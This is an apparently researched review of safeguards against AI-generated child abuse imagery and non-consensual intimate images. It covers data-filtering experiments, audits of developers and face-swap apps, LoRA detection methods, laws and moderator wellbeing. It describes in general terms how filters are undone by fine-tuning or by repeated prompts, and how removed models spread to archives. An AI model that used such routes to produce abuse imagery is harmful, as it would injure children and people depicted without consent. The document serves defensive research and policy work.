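The team also simulated a detector that missed nothing. They used an open-weight model and Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's training had ended, so the model couldn't have seen it. They tried its name and 20 descriptions, repeating each description five times, and never got a picture of it. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of Sprigatito, 87 of 100 generated images showed the character wearing glasses. Only one team member counted the images, but a few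 doubtful pictures wouldn't explain an effect this large.

The filter had side effects on harmless requests. The model trained on the larger filtered dataset had more trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because most of its playground pictures had contained children. Both filtered models drew older women when asked for a "mother". A filter that discarded fewer harmless images fixed some of these problems but caused others.

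Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering gives "limited protection to closed-weight models and no protection to open-weight models". The finding of no protection applies to people who fine-tune the model or obtain a version that someone else has fine-tuned. A person who downloads a filtered model and only types prompts faces the same small obstacle as a user of a hosted one. That obstacle may be even smaller for commercial models. The models in the experiment were trained on far fewer images than commercial ones, and the researchers expect models trained on more data to need fewer attempts.

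### Combining what a model saw only apart

The filtered datasets still contained some children in glasses. Kale and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, ran a cleaner test of whether models can combine features by removing every example of the combination. Using celebrity portraits, they trained models on 4,000 people with blonde hair, none wearing glasses, and a varying number of people with glasses, none blonde. The models could still generate blonde people wearing glasses.

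They did so much more often as the number of examples grew. About 0.1% of the images showed the combination with 750 pictures of people in glasses, and 1.5% did with 1,000. If a threshold like this held for large models, a developer could make a combination rare by removing most examples of one part, without finding every one.

The researchers' other test makes that less likely. It used black hair and a generation method meant to bring out everything the model could do. With 250 pictures of people in glasses, 27% of the images showed the combination, and even with 64 pictures, about 9% did. Hair colour changed along with the method, so the method may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who checks only what a model tends to draw could badly underestimate what a persistent user can get from it.

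The threshold itself probably won't carry over to commercial models, since the tested models were small and trained only on faces. Kale and colleagues do not determine how it would change in larger models.

### What a stand-in can prove

According to Kale and colleagues, only the police may generate CSAM in the US, so developers there either use harmless substitutes to test whether their models can produce it or don't test for it.

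The filtering experiment gave direct evidence that the filter failed, because the models could still draw children. The experiment used glasses as a substitute for sexual content, so it is an inference that the models would combine children with sexual content as readily. Creţu and colleagues concede that abuse imagery is more complex than a child in glasses, so a model's abilities may differ. Mai and colleagues add that a model may represent the prohibited content differently in its weights, or that offenders may adapt models in ways the substitute doesn't reproduce.

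Testing a safeguard with harmless stand-in images can reveal that it is weak more reliably than it can prove that it is strong. If a filter fails after 12 attempts at a harmless picture, a developer has little reason to trust it against offenders. Withstanding 10,000 attempts would be encouraging, but researchers can't try every prompt and every kind of fine-tuning, and offenders may be willing to leave a computer running for days.

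In England and Wales, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 includes a defence for organisations that the government authorises to test whether an AI system can produce CSAM or NCII. Mai and colleagues report that the defence was not yet in operation as of November 2026. They suggest that authorised organisations use it to repeat experiments done with stand-ins, this time testing the real capability. If the results agreed, researchers elsewhere could rely on stand-ins with more confidence. The US has no comparable exemption.

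### Filtering that lasted longer in language models

Filtering has worked much better in at least one other setting. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining data. Like the image researchers, they tested a harmless substitute, using exam-style questions on related biology. The filtered models knew little about the subject but were as capable as unfiltered models at unrelated tasks. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

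The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, while safeguards that developers add after training typically fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Another safeguard prevented this, but no combination of safeguards survived an attack that used both fine-tuning and information in the prompt.

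O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. They suggest this may explain why other teams had poor results when they filtered out toxic text.

The appearance of children seems closer to the second case, because pictures of children are common and a model that already draws adults, faces and clothes has little left to learn. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data for retraining to be an attacker's main bottleneck, and note that the biology datasets and tests they relied on had cost more than $200,000 to make. Creţu and colleagues needed only 1,000 ordinary pictures. The result from Creţu and colleagues is therefore the better guide to image models, while the language-model result gives some hope for material that is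 rare and hard to collect.

### What developers promise and what they report

Thorn and All Tech Is Human published safety recommendations for AI developers in 2024, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google pledged to follow them. The recommendations include testing models with substitute concepts before release. Developers can also use prompt filters and account controls on hosted models, but for open-weight models the recommended measures are most of what they can do.

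Creţu and colleagues found no agreed definition of data filtering in public policy or research, so a developer's pledge to filter could mean removing only known CSAM or removing every person from the data. An earlier research team that removed every person couldn't get its model to draw people at all. Filtering this heavily makes a model safe in this respect but useless for most purposes.

Developers of open-weight models publish little about their safeguards. Kamachee and colleagues chose ten popular families of open-weight video models in October 2025 and searched the developers' reports for safeguards against sexual misuse. They also wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply.

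| Safeguard | Developers that mentioned it, out of 10 | Detail given |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from training data | 2 | One sentence in a report; one unspecified procedure, by email |
| Unlearning or other protection in the weights | 0 | None |
| Testing whether the model can make sexual content | 2 | One section that also covers CSAM; one unspecified procedure, by email |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | None |
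| A licence that prohibits NCII | 5 | From one sentence to two sections |

The most common safeguard was therefore a licence term, which does not change the model. No developer reported testing its model after fine-tuning, although people who misuse open-weight models often use fine-tuned versions. Only one developer mentioned filtering in its report. It had released a model that people used disproportionately for sexual content, so either its filter missed a lot or users trained the ability back in.

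Kale and colleagues found similar omissions when they audited 14 widely used image and video generators, both hosted and open. Nine had a public model card, the document in which developers describe a model and its tests. Only the cards for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2, both hosted, covered CSAM. Four of the nine models with cards have downloadable weights, and none of their cards reported tests involving children, explicit images or CSAM.

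Both teams warn that the lack of a statement doesn't prove a developer has no safeguards. Some developers may have written about theirs in other languages, and others may fear that publishing details would help offenders find weak points. But volunteer moderators and regulators can't give a company credit for safeguards that nobody outside it can see.

*ALADDIN* (October 2026) presents a fast face-swapping model meant to help identity-verification systems learn to recognise fakes. Its developers took a more careful approach by releasing a detector for the model's pictures first and saying they would share the weights only with approved researchers, under terms that prohibit impersonation and non-consensual content. The detector recognises only this model's output. Anyone who receives the weights could still pass them on, but vetting a few researchers at least keeps the file away from casual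 users at first.

### Hosted services that failed

Hosting a model gives a company the means to prevent abuse, but the company still has to use them. In late December 2025, people began using Grok, xAI's assistant on X, to undress women in photographs the women had posted. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted 7,751 sexualised images in a single hour on 8 January 2026, according to an NBC News report cited by Kamachee and colleagues. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) gives an estimated peak of 6,700 an hour before X put the feature behind a paywall. As in the earlier study of Grok conversations, "sexualised" may not always mean nude.

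These requests all went through xAI's own system, so the company could have refused them from the start. xAI had deliberately allowed its video generator to make sexual content, which Kamachee and colleagues call unusual among leading hosted services. After a backlash, X limited some of the images, but NBC News reported that Grok would still make them.

Kamachee and colleagues had studied Grok's video generator only weeks earlier and found that in November 2025 it was less overrepresented in sexual forums than the open-weight models most used for sexual content. Their method measured what users of those forums discussed, so they couldn't have used it to foresee that a different Grok feature would let millions of ordinary users edit strangers' photographs.

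Smaller companies often have no controls. Daffalla and colleagues found 420 face-swap apps in Apple's and Google's stores and could test 155. For each app, they uploaded an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and another of a nude body, then asked the app to put the face on the body. They did this with four pairs of pictures, covering men and women with lighter and darker skin, because nudity detectors can work less well for some groups.

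In Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*, 109 of the 155 apps, or 70%, blocked none of the researchers' attempted swaps. Another 16 refused some attempts, and only 30 refused consistently. The share without safeguards was 80% in Apple's store and 59% in Google's. The researchers did not disguise the pictures or try to get around a filter, so a basic nudity check on uploads would probably have stopped many of these swaps.

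None of the apps advertised itself as a tool for making nudes, and most had no terms specifically prohibiting it. A store that searches app descriptions for warning signs would therefore miss them. Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, told Indicator that the underlying models weren't designed to prevent this use and that neither the app makers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions. The tests covered only apps that let users supply both pictures, so the 70% figure doesn't apply to face-swap apps in general.

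App makers can still add a check in their next update, and Apple and Google can remove apps that don't. Nobody can do the same for a model already on thousands of personal computers.

### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open-weight models argue that a few companies shouldn't control a technology this important. O'Brien and colleagues list the benefits as transparency, open research and access for people who can't afford to train a large model. Open weights also help safety research. For example, the team that tested perfect filtering needed a released model whose weights it could retrain.

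Critics point to the large share of generated abuse material that comes from open-source models. The IWF wants the British government to require companies to evaluate and safeguard models before release. In a poll of 2,204 British adults, reported in IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), 82% wanted regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe by design. The published results don't show whether respondents would accept losing open models to achieve that.

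Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards on new models are useful even though unsafe models are already in circulation, because many people who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill and even a modest obstacle will stop some of them. They draw a comparison with film piracy, where removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is imperfect because a would-be pirate can buy the film instead, while someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal substitute. But a teenager acting on impulse may still give up.

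The best evidence on whether developers' safeguards carry over to models run locally comes from three generations of one family of open-weight image models. The developer filtered sexual images out of the training data for the second generation, then apparently stopped doing so for the third. On one large model-sharing site, users had published 37,075 sexual adaptations of the first generation, 186 of the second and 19,015 of the third.

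These numbers exaggerate the filter's effect. The second generation was unpopular for every purpose. The ratios that Kamachee and colleagues report imply that it had only about 900 non-sexual adaptations, compared with roughly 76,000 for the first generation and 28,000 for the third. Sexual adaptations made up about a third of the total for the first generation, a sixth for the second and two-fifths for the third. A fall by half is still substantial, and some users said they had abandoned the model because of the filter. But they could go back to the earlier version, so the total amount of sexual imagery may not have fallen. Most sexual adaptations also aren't necessarily for abuse.

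The evidence for and against filtering training data concerns different groups of users. Creţu and colleagues consider determined offenders, who already break the law, share techniques and can wait. A safeguard that a short round of training removes won't stop them. Kamachee and colleagues mostly consider casual users who take whichever tool is easiest. A developer could accept both findings and still filter its data to make misuse less convenient, without claiming that the model is safe.

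Filtering also affects lawful users, because a model needs the same or nearly the same abilities to make consensual sexual images as to make NCII. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge this conflict. They recommend filtered training data, unlearning, tests that include fine-tuning, and staged releases rather than a ban on open-weight models. In a staged release, a company first offers a model on its own servers and watches how people misuse it. They concede that this may burden academics and small developers more than large companies.

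Some lawmakers have begun to regulate safeguards. A 2025 Arkansas law lets the attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the developer had no "reasonable safeguards" against it. For an open-weight model, a court might have to decide whether a filter that users can undo by fine-tuning is reasonable.

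## What must model hosts and open-source maintainers moderate?

Open-source communities have to moderate files that nobody can judge by sight. Model hosts, websites where people publish AI models for download, may hold complete models, LoRAs, datasets, code and example images that advertise a model. Hash matching and classifiers work on the example images as on any other uploaded image, but not on a LoRA, which contains only numbers.

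The largest hosts are companies with staff, but volunteers do similar moderation work when they maintain a dataset, a shared collection of LoRAs or a free image program that accepts other people's plug-ins.

### What people upload

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) used 99 keywords to search eight hosts for image models that uploaders advertised for purposes the hosts' rules prohibit or restrict. It found 23,947, of which 22,806 were LoRAs. An AI model classified them by their descriptions, with about 90% accuracy on a sample that human experts checked.

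Only part of that total concerns abuse. About three-quarters of the models were for sexual content, which can include drawings and invented adults, and more than a third imitated copyrighted characters. The researchers put 935 in a category for real people's likenesses and 1,105 in one for minors in sexual contexts. They counted versions and copies of the same model separately, which raises the totals, but a keyword search misses models with innocent descriptions, which lowers them.

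Wang and colleagues also found 1,102 projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, that used some of these models. Only 15 of them were built for harmful services. One was a role-play program that paired a text model without safeguards with an image model made for explicit pictures, and one of its characters was a 17-year-old girl. A moderator looking only for illegal pictures would have missed this, because the warning sign was in a character description.

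### The study of 35,000 models of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 public models tagged "Celebrity" on one large host. People had downloaded these models about 14.9 million times, and about 80% of them were LoRAs. An initial check showed that almost all models with this tag were photorealistic models of an identifiable person.

For a closer look, they searched two hosts for models from two popular families and read the names and descriptions of 15,349 of them. They labelled about 2,080 as models of identifiable people, 96% of them women, and found no sign that any of these people had consented. They didn't run any of the models, because that would have produced more images of people without their consent.

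The headline figure counts all models of people's likenesses, not only those made for NCII. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the 34,439 as "sexy" and well under 1% as "nude" or "nsfw". But the host banned sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags. Users can also combine a likeness LoRA with a model that makes explicit pictures. Some of the "celebrities" were hardly famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

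A fairly small group uploaded most of the models. Of the 2,804 accounts that uploaded them, about half had uploaded just one, while a single account had uploaded 975. A host could therefore remove many models quickly by banning a few prolific uploaders.

One of the two hosts prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people in it, yet Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 such models there. The other, which held most of them, banned suggestive pictures of real people on its pages but didn't clearly ban models that could make them. It was stricter about children, and reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM. The researchers found no model there designed to make photorealistic images of minors.

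### What the hosts changed

Payment companies did much to change these rules. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes one host that "temporarily" restricted models for pornography and celebrities. 404 Media also reported that the host with the 34,439 models first stopped content showing real people from earning money and made it harder to find, then in May 2025 banned models designed to reproduce real people, citing payment processors and new laws.

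The host gave uploaders a short period before it removed their models. Users organised to archive the models and re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another large host, according to 404 Media.

A ban on likeness models also does not cover tools that need only one photograph of the target. Stan (2026) reported in The Next Web that a European watchdog had tested nine leading image tools on one large host. Seven would undress a woman when asked plainly, and only 3% of the tools on the host had any moderation.

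### Abuse images in public datasets

Kale and colleagues note that developers often take training images from the internet with minimal cleaning, and that investigators have found CSAM in datasets behind popular models. The best-known case is a public list of more than five billion links to captioned images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected abuse images among the linked images. He narrowed the search using the dataset's own estimates of which pictures were explicit, then used hash matching and help from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which confirmed 1,008.

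The non-profit behind the dataset withdrew it that month. It then compared its links and image hashes with lists from child-protection organisations, so its members didn't have to open the pictures. In August 2024 it published a new version that left out 2,236 of the original links, fewer than one in two million.

Researchers who depended on the official copy went without it for eight months. Anyone with an older copy had to clean or delete it. Models already trained on the data stayed in circulation, although Thiel recommended withdrawing those that lacked safeguards. Nobody seems to have measured the burden on the projects involved.

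Abuse images in a dataset can also harm individual developers who use it. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported more than 120 images of known victims in a dataset used to build nudity detectors. More than 250 academic works had cited or used it. An app developer had uploaded a copy to his Google cloud storage while testing his own detector, and Google suspended his account. Volunteers can spare their users this by asking a hotline, or a company with access to hash lists, to check a dataset before they publish it.

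### Why a host can't run a suspect model

Someone who suspects that a LoRA makes abuse images can't check by generating images with it. *Evaluation without Generation* explains that in the US and several other places, even a failed attempt to generate CSAM is illegal, whatever the motive. Mai and colleagues point out that if the suspected target is an adult, sampling the model risks creating new intimate images of the person who complained.

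A harmless test result wouldn't prove the model safe either, because some LoRAs produce what they were trained to produce only when the prompt contains particular words. There are also too many files for people to test one by one. One host reported that users trained hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs on its service in one month.

### Lists of known files and descriptions

The simplest alternative is a list of exact hashes of models that other hosts have removed, and Wang and colleagues recommend that hosts share such hashes. Exact hashes match only identical copies, but models often spread that way. Of the models Wang and colleagues found, 40.76% were copies that hosts had mirrored from elsewhere. Mai and colleagues say that models have no counterpart to the perceptual hashes used to recognise altered pictures, and that methods for recognising altered models are at an early stage.

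Model descriptions help moderators when uploaders are honest. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a July paper from the UK AI Security Institute, examined the metadata of 63,288 image LoRAs on a large host. About 21% came from training software that records detailed settings and information about the training images. Another 45% came from software that records little more than the base model, the amount of training and one activating word. Uploaders can write whatever they like in any of this metadata.

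Wang and colleagues looked at 942 collections that stored copies for a model archive and found that 80% had no description or an empty one. These pages give little help to a host that waits for users to report bad models.

For models of real people, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts require evidence of consent before publishing. A woman would then not have to prove that a LoRA depicts her. A volunteer who runs a small collection can apply the same rule by asking uploaders for evidence of consent and removing the file if they don't answer. Fans couldn't share harmless models of actors without consent, but the volunteer wouldn't need to judge what each file can do.

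### Testing a LoRA with random noise

The image models in question start from random noise and turn it into a picture in many small steps. Gaussian probing, the method that *Evaluation without Generation* proposes, uses the start of that process without producing a picture. The software attaches the LoRA to its base model, feeds in random noise and records the model's internal activity at each step. If *h*(νⱼ) is the average activity for the noise sample νⱼ, the LoRA's signature after *m* samples is

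Φ = (1/*m*) × [*h*(ν₁) + … + *h*(νₘ)].

A simple classifier then learns which signatures belong to which kind of LoRA.

The researchers tested the method on real CSAM-specialised LoRAs, which authorised organisations held throughout. There were 18 for one base model, 34 for a second and 74 for a third. The researchers compared them with about 1,000 ordinary and adult LoRAs from a public host. The method caught every CSAM-specialised LoRA. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary LoRAs for the first two base models and 4.21% for the third. It also flagged a few adult LoRAs, which might have been errors or undetected abuse models.

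The perfect detection rate is uncertain because the groups tested were small. A method that missed 15% of such files would still catch all 18 in the smallest group about one time in 20. A method that missed about 4% would catch every file in the group of 74 equally often.

False alarms burden large hosts more than small ones. Suppose a host receives 100,000 LoRAs a month, 10 of them specialised for CSAM, and the test wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Reviewers would have about 1,000 harmless files to check. At ten minutes each, that would take about 167 hours, a month of full-time work, and they still couldn't run the files. A volunteer collection that receives 50 LoRAs a month would get about one false alarm every two months.

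### Reading the weights

Africa and colleagues' method doesn't run the model at all. A LoRA changes part of its base model by adding a grid of numbers, Δ*W*, to the existing weights. In the simplest case, the effect on an input *x* is

Δ*W* *x* = γ(*a*ᵀ*x*)*w*.

Here *a* determines which inputs activate the LoRA, *w* is what it then adds to the picture, and γ is the strength. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, recovers the direction of *w*, called *u*₁, from Δ*W*, whatever the strength. The researchers calculated *u*₁ for each layer that connects the text request to the picture, joined the results into one long list of numbers and trained a simple classifier on it. This needs no specialised graphics hardware.

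The researchers trained 957 LoRAs on legal pictures for the main test. Of these, 300 were trained on synthetic faces of children, young people or adults, 300 on animals and plants sorted by genus, and 357 on birds, scenes, objects, textures and types of land. The researchers varied the training settings at random so that the classifier couldn't use them as a shortcut.

They report accuracy mainly as AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random item from a category higher than a random item outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

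| Test | Reading the weights | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Telling apart LoRAs of children, young people and adults | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Telling apart all seven kinds of subject | 0.976 | 0.986 |

Combining the methods raised the second score to between 0.993 and 0.995. These scores measure ranking, which is easier than choosing one answer. When the weight-reading classifier assigned each LoRA to one of the seven categories, its accuracy averaged about 76% across the categories.

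The age classifier also gave no confident label to any of 627 LoRAs unrelated to age. When the researchers trained LoRAs to show a face of a particular age only in response to a special word, the overall score for age fell to 0.83, but the score for children stayed at 0.96.

Africa and colleagues tested the method only on legal substitutes, so their paper doesn't show that it finds LoRAs for CSAM. A classifier that recognises children's faces would also flag a grandmother's LoRA of her grandchildren. A host would need a second signal for sexual content, and the researchers warn that good results on harmless subjects don't guarantee that the method generalises to LoRAs that combine children with sexual content. Each base model also needs its own classifier. The main test used a model family that accounted for only 4% of the LoRAs in their survey, though they report similar results for two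 newer families.

A volunteer could in principle train this kind of classifier, since it needs only legal pictures, but not the noise test's CSAM classifier, which was trained on files that only authorised organisations may hold. Neither method identifies which adult a LoRA depicts, so hosts still have to rely on complaints and evidence of consent to moderate NCII.

### Does removal only move the files?

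Critics of removal can point to what happened after the largest host tightened its rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, many of its models appeared on an archive with no published content policy. In Wang and colleagues' sample, 79% of the models added to the archive that April arrived on 24 April. The number of new uploads to the original host that break common rules barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. Wang and colleagues later found that 997 of the 8,318 models they examined on the archive were still available there after disappearing from their original host.

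That is 12% of the archive's sample. The share of all removed models that survive may differ, because Wang and colleagues couldn't count those that nobody had archived.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied the same problem for images. In spring 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and a large deepfake site closed within a week. They counted posts on three other sites each week for 48 weeks, and used the other kinds of pornography posted on each site to estimate how many sexual deepfakes people would have posted without the two events. Actual posting stayed at or above the estimate on all three sites, and requests for new fakes rose.

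Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity moved instead of falling. However, they measured only the sites that people could move to, not the site that closed, so total activity might still have fallen. On one of the three sites, the rise began before either event. They acknowledge that earlier research on bans is mixed. Some bans reduced activity on the original platform, while others sent people to less visible places.

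The best reply is that moved files still have to be hosted somewhere. For 2,099 of its models, the archive pointed to copies on one mainstream host, where only 424 accounts had uploaded them. That host has rules and staff, and it could remove the copies if the host that banned the originals sent it a list. Without such a list, removal mostly hinders people who don't know where to look next, though that may include many of the teenagers who make fakes of classmates.

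### Laws against abuse generators

Lawmakers have begun to ban the tools as well as the images, and they use different tests to decide which tools count.

| Law | What it bans | What decides a case |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Making, possessing or distributing a "CSA image generator"; a separate offence covers generators of NCII | Whether someone made it with the intention of producing such images |
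| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act 2025 | Developing or distributing an AI system for CSAM or NCII | Whether that was the sole intent |
| Tennessee HB 0769 | Knowingly possessing, distributing or producing tools for CSAM | Whether the tool was designed for that purpose |
| Minnesota HF 1606 | Letting users "nudify" an identifiable person, doing it for them or advertising it | What the website, software or service does |

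Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions under the generator offences in either country, so nobody knows how much evidence of intent a court will want. A file's name, its advertising or the prompts stored with it may show intent. Intent would be harder to prove for a LoRA found on a seized disk with none of these, because a model's ability to make abuse images doesn't prove that someone built it for that purpose.

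The EU's ban on AI systems for CSAM and NCII carries a maximum fine of €35 million, according to *EU AI Act Deepfakes* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software.

The English offence covers possession, so a volunteer who keeps a suspect LoRA to study it could be taking a legal risk. She should take the page down, avoid downloading the file to her own machine, and ask the police what to preserve. Older laws on abuse images might also cover a model, but this is unsettled. Both countries treat data that can be turned into an illegal image as equivalent to the image, but a model seldom stores its training pictures so directly. One study that Mai and colleagues cite recovered only 109 near-copies from 350,000 of the most frequently repeated training images. LoRAs train on far fewer pictures and may store more of them, but researchers have studied this less.

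Section 111 of the 2026 Act provides a defence for authorised testing, but it is not yet in operation and won't protect a volunteer without authorisation. A host might eventually be able to send a suspect file to an authorised tester, though no such service seems to exist yet.

### A general-purpose tool

Suppose a retired engineer in Manchester maintains a free program for repairing old photographs. It fills in torn or stained areas with an image model, and users can add LoRAs, such as one that imitates 1930s film. Someone writes to tell him that pupils at a school are using it to make fake nudes of classmates.

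He didn't make the program for this, so the English offence, as worded, shouldn't apply, and neither should the laws in Texas and Tennessee. Minnesota's law is based on what software does, but it exempts software that requires the "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill" by a person. Installing the program, choosing a model and adjusting the result takes some skill, and a court would have to decide whether that is enough.

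His position would change if he accepted a contributor's plug-in that undresses people in one click, since it needs no skill and has one obvious purpose. He should refuse it, remove any similar plug-in from the project's directory, and say in the contribution rules that the project doesn't accept features, presets or example images for sexualising real people. A short note of each decision would help him show what he intended.

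Users could remove a filter from a downloaded photo-restoration program, but if the maintainer also runs a demo on their own website, they can block nude images in uploads and results there. Some harmless restorations would fail, such as a 1950s photograph of a baby in a tin bath, but the owners of those photos could still use the downloaded program.

He also shouldn't ask the person who wrote to him to send the fakes as proof, because they are pictures of schoolchildren. He should tell that person to contact the police, the IWF or the school. If people post links to the fakes in the project's public discussion, he should report the links and then delete them.

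## What does the work do to moderators, and what protects them?

Between a quarter and a half of paid moderators report symptoms of depression or trauma above the level that usually calls for a proper assessment. Researchers know much less about volunteers, and there seems to be no controlled study of whether generated images affect moderators differently from photographs. Evidence on what protects moderators is also limited, but letting them uncover part of a blurred image looks more useful than blurring it permanently, and support from other people seems to matter at least as much as any viewing tool.

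### What the studies measure

Burnout is exhaustion and detachment that build up under long-lasting demands. Researchers often measure only the exhaustion. For example, in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) asked people whether a job would leave them feeling "emotionally drained" or "used up at the end of the work day".

Secondary traumatic stress resembles post-traumatic stress, but it affects people who see or hear about what happened to someone else. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, measured it by asking people to rate 17 statements from 1 to 5, including one about difficulty separating work from personal life.

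The symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) include unwanted memories, avoidance of reminders and lasting changes in mood. The DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, also requires a traumatic event. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) explain in *I've Seen Enough* that repeated exposure to the details of other people's trauma can count, but exposure through pictures or screens counts only if it is work-related.

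It is unclear how this rule applies to volunteers and generated images. A person who runs a forum as a hobby may not count as working, and an image of an invented child may not show a real event. A clinician might therefore hesitate to make the diagnosis even if the volunteer has every symptom.

Researchers call a score above a questionnaire's cut-off a probable diagnosis, because an actual diagnosis requires an interview with a trained person.

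### Paid moderators

Ruth Spence of Middlesex University in London and her colleagues have published several of the main studies. In *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators*, they reported from interviews that moderators' symptoms fitted post-traumatic and secondary traumatic stress, and compared moderators' situation to that of emergency and social workers.

The team then surveyed 167 self-described moderators anonymously online for *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*. They answered ten questions about their distress over the past week, scored from 0 to 40 in total. A score of 13 or more suggests depression, and 47.6% scored that high. But anyone with the link could respond, and people harmed by the job may have been more inclined to.

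Spence and DeMarco repeated the survey in 2025 at one company that moderates for the entertainment industry. About 160 of its roughly 200 moderators replied, and 54 of them (34%) scored 13 or more. Depending on how the other 40 or so would have scored, the share among all the moderators could be anywhere from 27% to 47%. The average score was 10.7, compared with 4.7 in a study of the general population.

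Just over a third of these moderators had encountered CSAM. The survey covered distressing content in general, so it can't show how much of the distress came from abuse images.

Gauthier and colleagues, psychologists at the University of Washington, used questionnaires for PTSD and depression. They surveyed 166 moderators, mostly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, and compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who did technical support or labelled data. They also gave both American groups clinical interviews.

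| | International moderators | US moderators | US technical workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 166 | 19 | 26 |
| Hours a day with distressing content | 3.0 | 4.7 | Not part of the job |
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| PTSD, by interview | No interviews | 5.3% | 0% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Moderate or severe physical symptoms, such as headaches | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |

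The PTSD rate was much lower in the interviews than in the questionnaires. Only one of the 19 American moderators met the full criteria when interviewed, although five had scored above the questionnaire's cut-off. The questionnaire asks about trauma from any part of a person's life, which may explain why some technical workers scored high.

With only 19 people, one case is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 26%. The interviews still found that the moderators had more severe PTSD symptoms on average than the comparison group and were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder.

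### Does the amount of exposure matter?

Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The weekly and monthly group's scores differed by only about 0.2 points from those of people who saw it less often or never.

Gauthier and colleagues found that daily hours spent with such content did not significantly predict PTSD or depression symptoms among the international moderators. Everyone in their sample did this work for at least six hours a week, so they were comparing only people with heavy exposure. They also adjusted for distress over unwanted memories of the work. Exposure may cause harm partly through that distress, so the adjustment could hide part of the effect of longer hours.

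The two results are compatible if daily exposure is worse than occasional exposure but a few extra hours make less difference. Most volunteers would then be in the safer group, since CSAM reports are rare on most small servers. But both studies mostly collected data at a single point in time, so they can't rule out that distress makes people remember more of the bad images.

International moderators had worse PTSD and depression symptoms if they had told fewer people about their work, had weaker social connections, or coped by avoiding the problem. This is a concern for volunteers, because someone who moderates alone may have nobody who understands the job and cannot legally show anyone what she saw.

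### Volunteers and why they quit

Research on volunteer moderators mostly covers communities such as Reddit and Twitch, a live-streaming service. Spence and DeMarco, summarising this research, report that harassment and abuse are common and that volunteers often feel unappreciated or guilty. Some burn out from the workload as well as from harmful content, and the effects can reach their lives offline. The title of a 2022 study by Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues, which Spence and DeMarco cite, lists burnout, conflict and harmful behaviour as reasons volunteers quit.

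Several of these causes have nothing to do with images, so software that hides disturbing pictures won't help a volunteer who quits because members keep insulting her.

The main figure for the Fediverse comes from IFTAS, which found in 2025 that one in five moderators reported trauma or burnout, about the same share as in every year since 2023. A later IFTAS article described this group as people whose moderation had harmed their mental health, including through "trauma, exhaustion, or withdrawal from community life". That description is much broader than a diagnosis of PTSD, and the cause could be spam floods or hate speech as easily as CSAM.

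The survey shows that such harm recurs, but it can't establish how common it is among all volunteers. IFTAS's appeal for responses, *The Moderator Experience* (2025), mentioned the previous year's burnout figure and asked about wellbeing, which may have attracted moderators who were struggling. But people who have already quit moderating are unlikely to answer the survey.

The steady share of people reporting burnout since 2023 is also weak evidence that burnout hasn't changed. The 2025 report gives roles for 110 people. If that many answered the burnout question each year, even a random sample could easily miss a rise from 20% to 25%. The total number of people who have burned out could also grow while the share stays steady, because those who leave may be replaced in the next survey by newer volunteers who are burning out.

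Experienced moderators appear to be leaving. IFTAS reports that those with three to six years of experience are "falling away sharply", and that 8.6% of respondents were new in 2025, down from 18.4% a year earlier. Respondents still ranked wellbeing resources eighth of ten kinds of help they wanted, well below regulatory guidance and shared blocklists. They may prefer a lighter workload to advice on coping with it. One told IFTAS, "If I disappear for a week, everything piles up".

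### Does it help to know that an image is generated?

Kale and colleagues list the effect of AI-generated CSAM on red teamers, the people who test AI models for harmful output, as an open research problem. The same question is open for moderators.

Even a correct AI label on an image doesn't rule out a real victim, so a moderator seldom knows that no child was present. If she did know, she might find the image easier to bear because she might not worry that abuse is still going on.

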